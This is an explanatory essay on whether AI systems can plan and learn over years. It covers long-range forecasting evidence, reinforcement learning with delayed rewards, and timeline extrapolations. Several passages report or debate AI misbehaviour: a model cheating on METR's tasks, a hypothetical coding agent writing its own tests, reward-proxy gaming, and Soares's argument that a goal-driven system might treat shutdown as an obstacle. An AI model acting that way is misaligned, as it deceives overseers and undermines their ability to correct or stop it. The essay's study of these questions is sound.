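Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, they added a measure of discrimination, which is roughly the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

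| Topic and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Accuracy fell with distance on both topics, as Barak and Edelman would expect. But squared error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons, and nuclear specialists' accuracy barely fell over 25 years.

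Comparing the forecasts with a simple baseline makes them look even less like weather forecasts. India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers during the period, so the right answer was yes for 5 of the 42 forecasts at 25 years. Someone who had known this total in advance and given every country the same 12% would have scored about 0.105, while the specialists scored 0.05. At five years only one answer was yes, and the same method would have scored 0.023, hardly worse than the specialists' 0.02. The specialists' advantage over the baseline was small at short range and large at long range, because so little happens in five years that "no" is nearly always right.

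On borders, the forecasters scored about 0.15 at 25 years, still slightly better than the equivalent baseline's 0.174. Specialists did no better than generalists at any time horizon. Extrapolating the trend, Tetlock and colleagues expect border forecasts to become no better than always guessing 50% shortly after 50 years.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that expertise helps where causes are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see the pattern. A state needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, gives a similar explanation, that nuclear weapons are a technical subject. By this account, how far ahead forecasts are useful depends on the subject, and Barak and Edelman would need different curves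 for different subjects instead of a single one.

These results have large limitations, most of which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. They chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters would have some chance of success, the samples were small, and the period was fairly calm. The nuclear specialists rated nuclear war as less likely than the generalists did, so a single nuclear war would have made the specialists' record on that question worse than the generalists'. The study also compares forecasters by their knowledge of a subject, not their intelligence. It does suggest that an AI system with a specialist's knowledge of every subject would predict distant events somewhat better, but only on some subjects.

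There is also some evidence on forecasts about three years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) to make predictions. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

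### How far ahead the AI results reach

AI systems have become good forecasters quickly, but all the results so far concern weeks or months. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced 1,000 regularly replaced questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark. The best came from the company Cassi AI. Another 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for questions about data series such as share prices.

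A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates how well they would do now. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with people who stopped competing two years ago. It also points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest time horizons.

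Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares its professional forecasters with AI bots on the same new questions. A negative score means the bots did worse. A team of the best bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027.

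In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. Hindustan Times notes that the cup tests forecasts over four months, not years, and that its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

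| Evidence | Forecasters | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, main leaderboard | AI and people | mostly short, scored from 50 days |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | AI and people | four months |
| Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament | people only | about three years |
| Tetlock and colleagues | people only | 5, 10 and 25 years |

AI systems can answer questions about the distant future. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one whether Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. After about five minutes, the system put the chance at 7% and gave sensible reasons, including that more than 200 viruses are involved. Nobody can score that forecast until 2040.

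Researchers could ask a model about past events instead, but it may have read what happened, or its search tool may find it. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions several papers with acknowledged leaks of this kind. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander describes the ideal experiment as removing everything a model knows about recent events and then asking it to predict them. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting over periods of years, though he says competent AI forecasters are too new for a rigorous test.

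### Does more intelligence still help?

Daniel Reeves argues that human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, so AI systems should level off close to the human level. He cites a study he co-wrote in 2010, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the odds at 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best people. He says sports leagues try to keep matches even, so a small gain there can represent a lot of skill. Adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which side was playing at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market was another 0.4 points better.

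The evidence since then is mixed. Hindustan Times cites work by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues showing that superforecasters told events from non-events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Skill therefore extended the useful range fivefold, far more than in the weather example, but still to less than a year. However, Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, reliably beat the market prices they had received with the questions. Whether the bots' rise continues past the professionals' level or stalls there will soon provide more evidence.

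AI systems already have a clear advantage in research. A forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and watched Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travels. With this research, it can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before.

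This method is least reliable when the future stops resembling the past, and a plan lasting years leaves more time for that to happen. Alexander gives the example of AI progress, which top human and machine forecasters have underestimated every year. In summer 2026, they saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, within the year.

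### Replies that don't depend on better forecasts

The director can arrange her plan so that she doesn't need some predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her town will grow either to the north or to the south. A clinic on the side that grows brings benefits worth $1,000,000, and one on the other side loses $600,000. If she builds now and her forecast is no better than a coin toss, she can expect $200,000. If she rents a small building for two years at a cost of $150,000, sees which way the town grows and then builds, she gets $850,000. A forecaster who built at once would have to be right 91% of the time to match that.

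The planner can also change what happens. If she has an option to buy the landowner's plot at a fixed price, she doesn't have to predict how much he will ask later. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much in influencing others, but a contract works without outwitting anyone. A planner who can influence events also needs to forecast how the odds would change if she acted. Poast makes this point about governments, which gain more from knowing what would raise or lower the chance that Iran will build a bomb than from knowing the chance itself.

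AI systems seem to be weaker at such conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to at the institute expect gradual improvement and think the best human forecasters are still ahead. The experts are now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

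Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI needs only one long strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every possible strategy fails. This is a fair criticism of the essay's title, but the AI still has to find the strategy. The fixed plan that beat every agent in CEO-Bench was found by trying out 24 plans. An agent that gets one attempt at a real company has to recognise a good plan in advance, which takes some prediction. A system that ran many small companies at once, and closed the failures early, could rely less on prediction.

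The most serious challenge to the idea that a human with AI advisers would nearly match an AI chief executive is that the AI could react faster. Such advisers already exist. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. If the human and the AI chief executive have equally good forecasts, forecasting gives neither an advantage. But the human still has to read the advice and decide, and the AI could respond to many small changes in that time.

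Chess is a discouraging precedent for the human side. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and programs used to beat programs alone, but nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since programs became much stronger, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. A company differs from a chess game because its chief executive often has to wait, for example for a permit or for the first year's patients, and quick decisions gain little during that time.

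### Which decisions rest on prediction

A decision depends heavily on prediction when it is expensive to reverse and the evidence comes late, as with the clinic's site or a ten-year lease. The director in the growing town could avoid the prediction only because renting was cheap. If waiting cost $500,000, perhaps because a rival would take the best plot, a forecaster who was right 70% of the time would do slightly better by building at once. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest for commitments like these, whose outcomes depend on many people's choices over several years. It is weaker where the causes are regular, as the nuclear specialists showed. Nobody has yet scored an AI system's predictions that far ahead.

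The director can adjust most of her other decisions as she goes, changing opening hours, staffing and supplies within weeks. A system that notices problems sooner and checks constantly has an advantage here that doesn't shrink as the plan gets longer. CEO-Bench required cash forecasts only four weeks ahead, and an organisation that corrects itself every week may not need to forecast much further than that for its day-to-day operations.

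Planners can partly control how many of their decisions depend on prediction and how many they can adjust later. A director who rents before she buys, and opens two rooms before she builds twenty, can adjust to some changes instead of having to predict them. She still has to choose which options to keep open, since each one costs money, and that choice also depends on a rough prediction of which changes are likely.

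## Training an AI system on outcomes that arrive late

A director who has opened several clinics can learn from how they turned out. Developers give AI systems similar experience through reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat the steps that came before a high reward. One complete attempt, from first step to final reward, is called an episode. A coding episode may take minutes, but an episode of opening a clinic would take three years.

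### One reward for many steps

If the reward comes only at the end, the training method needs a way to determine which steps deserve credit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The simplest methods give every token in an episode the same credit. Zhang's (2026) survey of work on the problem, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter episodes. An easy maths problem takes a model about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on a hard maths contest. In one set-up for repairing software, agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent fails because of one wrong tool call on its third turn, its dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as the wrong one.

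When an episode fails, training can penalize its good steps along with its bad ones. Over thousands of episodes, these unfair penalties tend to cancel out, because good steps appear more often in successes than in failures. But this takes many episodes and a fair share of successes, and both become scarce as tasks get longer.

Barak and Edelman argue that the training signal may shrink exponentially with the number of steps. If every step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a meaningful reward falls by the same factor with each step. They give no numbers, but with a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, about 37% of 100-step attempts (0.99^100) would avoid a dead end, compared with about 4 in 100,000 attempts of 1,000 steps.

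| Chance of a dead end per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Based on the table, developers could also keep training going by starting with short tasks and lengthening them as the system improves. A system that hits dead ends a tenth as often can attempt tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. The calculation counts only mistakes that the system can't undo. The agents that ported Bun made thousands of errors but repaired nearly all of them, so their rate of dead ends was very low. When a charity signs a bad ten-year lease, the mistake is closer to a dead end.

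Barak and Edelman attribute the success of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, partly to the small number of legal moves. AlphaZero could also return to an earlier position, try a different move and compare the results, whereas a director who has chosen a site can't go back to the month before her decision and try another.

### A thousand outcomes in two years

Even with a perfect method of assigning credit, an AI system needs outcomes to learn from. If developers run 1,000 copies of a system continuously for two years, or about 17,500 hours per copy, they collect about 17.5 million outcomes from one-hour tasks but only 1,000 from two-year plans.

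Outcomes of one-hour tasks also arrive continuously, so developers can adjust the system thousands of times over two years. The two-year plans all finish at the end of that period and allow only one round of adjustment. Checking whether the adjustment helped takes another two years, so ten rounds would take twenty years.

Running more copies of the system gives more outcomes per training round but doesn't shorten the round. A million copies would also need a million real clinics, with money and patients. Clinics that open in the same two years go through the same recession or epidemic, so the outcomes from a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand independent outcomes would.

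### The theory of long episodes

Theoretical results on episode length are more hopeful. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes a system needs must grow in proportion to their length. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, in a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of the length. The logarithm of 1,000 is one and a half times that of 100. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed even the logarithm, for a fixed number of situations and actions.

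A toy task in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) helps show how this can be true. An agent moves along a row of positions, each with two buttons. The correct button moves it forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. With ten positions, guessing all ten buttons works once in 1,024 tries on average, but an agent that remembers what each button did at each position will make at most ten mistakes. In Barak and Edelman's argument, a failed attempt is nearly worthless, but this agent learns from every failure. Wang and colleagues' algorithm also stores what followed each action in each situation, and it uses those records to simulate policies it has never tried.

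The proof assumes that the agent faces a limited number of situations (states) and can recognise each one when it recurs. It also assumes that every episode follows the same rules and that the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The assumption about reward is harmless because scores can be rescaled, but the others fail for a plan that lasts years. No director will face the same combination of town, donors, landowner and licensing rule twice, and the rule may change before she finishes.

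Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the number of states "can be huge". The number of episodes their theorem guarantees will be enough grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the episodes by about 32. Longer plans usually pass through more kinds of situation, so length can still make learning harder indirectly. The theorem also limits only the number of episodes, not the years they take. The algorithm uses earlier episodes to decide which ones to run next, so copies running in parallel could not complete all of them at once.

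Length alone therefore doesn't make a plan hard to learn. A plan of 10,000 steps through familiar situations could be easier to learn than one of sixteen unfamiliar decisions, if the results come quickly.

### Ord's argument about information

Toby Ord measures the difficulty of training on late outcomes in bits in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the AI governance group Oxford AIGI. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token of text. Ord estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits early on and about 3 bits by the end. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole episode. On tasks as long as METR's, an agent might write a million tokens before it gets that bit, so the same computing power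 yields around a millionth as much information as in pre-training.

A reward carries a full bit of information only if the system succeeds about half the time, because an expected failure provides very little information. At a success rate of 4 in 100,000, a thousand attempts yield about 0.7 bits. The 1,000 two-year plans would yield 1,000 bits at best, which is what pre-training gets from about 330 tokens, less than a page of text. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman's point that one bit a month is a slow way to learn to manage month-long projects.

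Ord doesn't claim this makes reinforcement learning useless. A graded reward can carry more than one bit, and knowing whether a plan worked is more useful than knowing how someone worded a forum comment. He suspects that this kind of training makes models very good at a narrow range of tasks and does little to improve them at others. If he is right, training on one kind of multi-year plan may not help a model much with another.

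In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that developers need about 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing when it answers. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this comparison are thin.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) is the most direct reply to the argument about bits. The essay accepts Ord's count but argues that the bits differ in value. Most of what a model learns from predicting tokens is irrelevant to finishing a particular task, while all the information in the reward is about that task. Models can make strong gains in as few as ten steps of reinforcement learning. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it a signal on every token,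 but works less well than training on the single reward. If the amount of information were what mattered, imitation should work much better.

The same essay concedes that reinforcement learning can change a pre-trained model only slightly, so it works only if the model already succeeds at the task reasonably often. Developers now first train models on extra material that resembles the target task. Nobody knows how often today's models would succeed at three-year plans, and it is unclear where enough suitable training material would come from.

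### Simulators

A simulator removes the wait for late outcomes, and CEO-Bench already compresses 500 days of a simulated company into a single run. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated small business for training as well as testing. The researchers recreate the exact state of a business on one morning between day 60 and day 85, then run four continuations from it with the same history and the same future random events. Any difference in results must come from what the model did after that morning, so the comparison gives a much clearer signal than a final balance would. Zhang proves that comparing actions from an identical restored state gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect, provided everything after the action follows the same rules.

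To guard against memorisation, the researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on four businesses, used a fifth to develop their method, and kept a sixth hidden for one final evaluation. But all six come from the same simulator, so success on the sixth could not show that what the model learned would work in a real shop. The runs also last 90 days, a small fraction of a multi-year plan.

Simulating people is harder than simulating sales, but *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes one encouraging case, a framework called UserRL. Its developers trained a mid-sized open model against simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. The model surpassed proprietary ones, and tests with real people confirmed the result.

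Other work has found that simulated people are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 simulated ones on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users inflated the agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. The automatic scores were also unrelated to quality as people perceived it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of research that similarly finds language models playing users more predictable and cooperative than people.

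The conversations in these studies end within minutes. In a simulation of a multi-year plan, a landowner would have to remember a slight for two years, hear about the clinic from a neighbour and change his mind for his own reasons. A planner trained on an agreeable simulated landowner might learn to rely on his goodwill. Training in a simulator can cover only the late consequences that its designers thought to include.

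### Interim rewards

Developers can also try to give the system some reward before the end. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment and closely related work from January 2024 to July 2026. Several recent methods divide a single final reward more intelligently. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the final result to estimate the value of individual steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides credit more or less finely at each point depending on how unlikely the model's own response was. It achieved the highest average success rates among the methods compared, but the tests used only small models, on household chores described in text and a simulated online shop.

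*Self-Credit* (2026) has the model help identify which of its actions mattered. When its context fills up, the model writes a summary that cites the turns it considers critical. Training then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task and reinforces those associated with success. This method outperformed the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research tasks.

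All of these methods start from the final outcome, so they make better use of each episode but don't shorten the wait. *Self-Credit* also needs successes and failures on the same task, and a director can't open the same clinic several times. To shorten the wait, developers would need a reward that arrives before the result, such as an expert's opinion of the site in the first month. Zhang regards such judges as proxies until someone has checked them against real results, and for a three-year plan that check takes three years. Another model isn't an obvious choice of judge either, since models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests.

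Training on a proxy can also teach an AI system the wrong lesson, as training on Universal Credit's high early running costs would have done. An agent rewarded for new patients in the clinic's first month might spend the whole budget on advertising.

### Records of human plans

Training on past human plans avoids the wait, because their outcomes have already arrived. Thousands of clinics have opened and closed, and many left minutes, budgets and emails behind. There is already a market for such records. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email* relays a Forbes report that start-ups sell their internal messages when they shut down, some for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Buyers use the messages to build simulated workplaces, known as gyms, for training agents. According to Futurism's *Whale Fall*, The Information reported that Anthropic was considering spending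 $1 billion on such gyms in a single year.

These archives may be a skewed sample, because the companies that sell them have usually failed. A system trained on them would learn from many plans that ended badly and few that ended well.

Learning long plans from fixed records is difficult even when the records are excellent. Park and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, with up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed common complications, such as interpreting camera images. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the hardest, in which a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. Models up to 35 times larger didn't fix the problem. Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks, because many of these methods estimate the value of each step from their own estimate for the next one, so small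 errors build up over a long task.

Performance improved a great deal when the researchers used methods that shorten the chain, for example by estimating over many steps at once. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a method uses only segments of fixed length, good and bad policies can become indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. For example, a cheap site and a good site for a clinic could look the same in a record that covers only the first six months.

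Records may also leave out what mattered. Zhang shows that a history of text, actions and results can fail to reveal even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose a charity opens many clinics, hires an experienced manager for half of them, and every clinic succeeds. It sent those managers to the difficult towns, but the records don't mention this. Perhaps those clinics would have failed without them. Or perhaps they would have succeeded anyway, and an experienced manager would have quarrelled with the staff and ruined a clinic in an easy town. Both stories fit the records, and more records of the same kind wouldn't show which is true.

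### Practice on short tasks

The easiest solution would be to train on short tasks and hope that the skill carries over to long ones. Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, even if people then use those systems for longer work. They also doubt that a system would make up for this by learning on the job. A worker reads perhaps two million tokens a year, while a large model trains on about a trillion. They equate this with five million years of reading, though their own figures give 500,000. Either way, the model learns most of what it knows before it starts work.

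*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that a policy generalises over the horizon if training it to reach nearby goals makes it better at reaching distant ones. For example, someone who has learned to walk from each street to the next can cross a city by joining up the short routes, because the streets stay where they are and she can tell at each corner how far she has got.

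Fewer parts of a charity's plan break down into short tasks, but some do, such as comparing builders' quotes or drafting a licence application. A system that does these well should do better over three years too. The agents in CEO-Bench had presumably never trained on anything like 500 days of running a company, yet some made millions. But short tasks don't give a system practice at waiting through a bad first year that was part of the plan.

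### Does skill at long plans bring long-term goals?

If developers found a way to train AI systems for long plans, they might also change what the systems pursue. Barak and Edelman think that training on short objectives offers some protection against this. They imagine an AI programmer that earns a reward for each piece of software that passes its tests, and then starts writing the tests as well. They argue that it would have no reason to write a faulty test, accepting a low reward now to collect easy rewards later, because it has learned to maximise each reward separately. In their view, a long-term goal would consistently emerge from such training only if pursuing it also helped with the short objective. In a footnote, they allow that training in short episodes could still produce long-term goals by accident.

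Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a very different view in 2023. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he says that an AI system "wants" an outcome if it keeps steering towards it despite obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings. Many surprises arise during a plan that lasts years, so a system that carries one out must keep returning to its target. He therefore treats skill at long plans and wanting as nearly the same thing. Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers intended, and that a system good at removing obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another.

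In the LessWrong discussion of Soares's post, Paul Christiano objected that this stretches the word "want". A system that gives good advice on getting X, and keeps adapting the advice as things change, will do the same for Y if asked. People can change what it pursues by changing the instructions, whereas the usual arguments about danger depend on the assumption that they can't. Another commenter predicted that by December 2025 AI systems would write novels as good as those in a typical bookshop without having general goals of their own. Others replied that nobody knew how to measure whether a system had such goals, which was the point in dispute.

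The evidence since then fits parts of both views. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks looks like the steering round obstacles that Soares described, towards a target the testers hadn't intended. But in METR's speedrun, agents often gave up early unless the harness prompted them. Both cases lasted days at most, so we can't tell from them whether a goal would outlast the task. Barak and Edelman's protection would also weaken if developers adopted long simulators, because a reward for a company's cash after 500 days is a long-term objective.

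A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that corporations often achieve long-term goals without any part of them wanting to. Universal Credit is similar, since the ministers who finished the programme hadn't started it. An agent that works from standing instructions and a memory file could also be like this, with its long-term goal kept in the file and not in the model. People could then change the goal by editing the file, as long as they controlled it.

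## AI Futures' forecast: extending the trend from hours to years

No AI system has yet carried out a three-year plan, so estimating when one might means extrapolating from shorter tasks. The best-known attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at nearly everything. The group mainly forecasts when AI could improve itself without human help, and focuses less on planning. But its method extended METR's chart from hours to years, and its later milestones cover all white-collar work, including the medical charity director's job.

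### How a time horizon becomes a date

The group's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that can replace an AI company's whole programming staff. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) starts from METR's chart. The forecasters guess what time horizon an automated coder would need and estimate how long the horizon takes to double. If growth stays exponential, these two numbers are enough to calculate a date.

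Another parameter, which METR's staff call the "doubling difficulty growth factor", controls whether doublings get easier or harder. At 1, every doubling takes the same effort. Below 1, each takes less effort than the one before, and the horizon grows faster than exponentially. The model measures effort in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better software.

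The model also allows for other changes in the trend. Growth in chips, investment and staff may slow, while AI systems that help with AI research may speed up progress. The forecasters run the model many times with different values to get a range of dates. They acknowledge that only some of these values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

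The required horizon is one of the guesses in the forecast. Nobody has built and timed tasks that take a year or more, so a horizon of that length refers to a hypothetical extension of METR's suite.

### From 16 hours to a working year

The basic calculation starts from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's task horizon in May 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so reaching it takes about seven doublings (2^7 = 128).

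| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 25 months | June 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months | September 2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | June 2030 |

The 3.6-month doubling time comes from press reports of METR's November tests, and the seven-month one is the average since 2019. Starting from the 40-hour working week that METR reported in November makes little difference. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would happen in July 2028.

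Simple extrapolations of this kind have so far predicted slower progress than occurred. According to Kwa's January note for METR, the 2025 paper used a doubling time of six to seven months and projected a horizon of one working month in 2030. At four months per doubling, models would reach that horizon in summer 2027.

All these dates are for a 50% success rate. Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon off METR's chart as four hours, two doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a working year about eight months after the 50% horizon does.

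The forecast is measured in labour time, which doesn't include waiting. The director's sixteen hours of decisions already fell within the May 2026 horizon. Seven more doublings add a great deal of desk work to that horizon, but none of the months between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right.

### Why the trend might speed up

Suppose an AI system can reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years. If the horizon kept doubling at a steady rate, the system's successors would need four more doublings to manage tasks of 160 years. But someone who can do any ten-year project has presumably mastered everything a longer one requires, so at some point the horizon should jump instead of doubling. The same point appears in the December model. Systems will eventually outperform people at every length of task, so the trend should "eventually shoot to infinity".

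The idea of grading general intelligence by task length goes back at least to 2023, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do them. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything. He argued that people can almost always divide projects that take far longer than a year into parts that don't require an overview of the whole.

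Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over many doublings. This table starts from a 16-hour task horizon and a first doubling that takes four months. It shows three cases, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling compared with the last | One working year | Ten working years | 160 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
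| 10% shorter | 21 months | 27 months | 31 months |
| equally long | 28 months | 41 months | 57 months |
| 10% longer | 38 months | 67 months | 116 months |

In the top row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months because the doubling times keep shrinking (4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on) and add up to a finite total. With a steady doubling time, the horizon never becomes infinite. The rows are fairly close at one working year and far apart at ten, so the assumed trend matters most for the longest tasks, where there is no data.

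The argument depends on the word "reliably". A system with a 50% chance in each decade of a failure it can't repair would complete half of its ten-year tasks, but only about one in 65,000 of its 160-year tasks (0.5 to the power of 16). Its horizon would stay finite however much it knew. For task length to stop mattering, the system would have to get better at noticing and repairing its mistakes.

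Even if the jump has to come, the argument doesn't establish whether it would begin at a horizon of a week or of fifty years. Kwa thinks there is a good argument for an eventual infinite horizon, but he notes that there is little data on how sharply growth will accelerate. He found that changing the growth factor alone in the AI Futures model can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

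His own model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. He admires the larger model's detail, but he thinks it is far too sensitive to the time horizon and easier to overfit.

### How the forecast changed during 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

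Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. The shorter doubling time matters more. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, nearly eleven doublings short of one year, and saving a month and a half on each doubling brings the date forward by well over a year.

If the doubling time stayed at four months, those eleven doublings would end in autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. His date therefore depends on growth speeding up, either because later doublings are easier or because AI systems help with the research. Someone who doubts both has no reason to accept mid-2028, even if they accept all of METR's published measurements.

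By August the forecasters were less satisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the method's weaknesses "huge". Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far growth will accelerate. They added two other ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They gave uplift the most weight.

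The basic uplift method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times. The gain would therefore grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the automated coder level in May 2028. The starting point is uncertain. METR had measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study it thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about four times in an April survey.

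Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The authors admit in a footnote that they may have leaned unconsciously towards values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

The November update followed METR's redacted study of Anthropic, which found that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as before. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence, saying it would help competitors.

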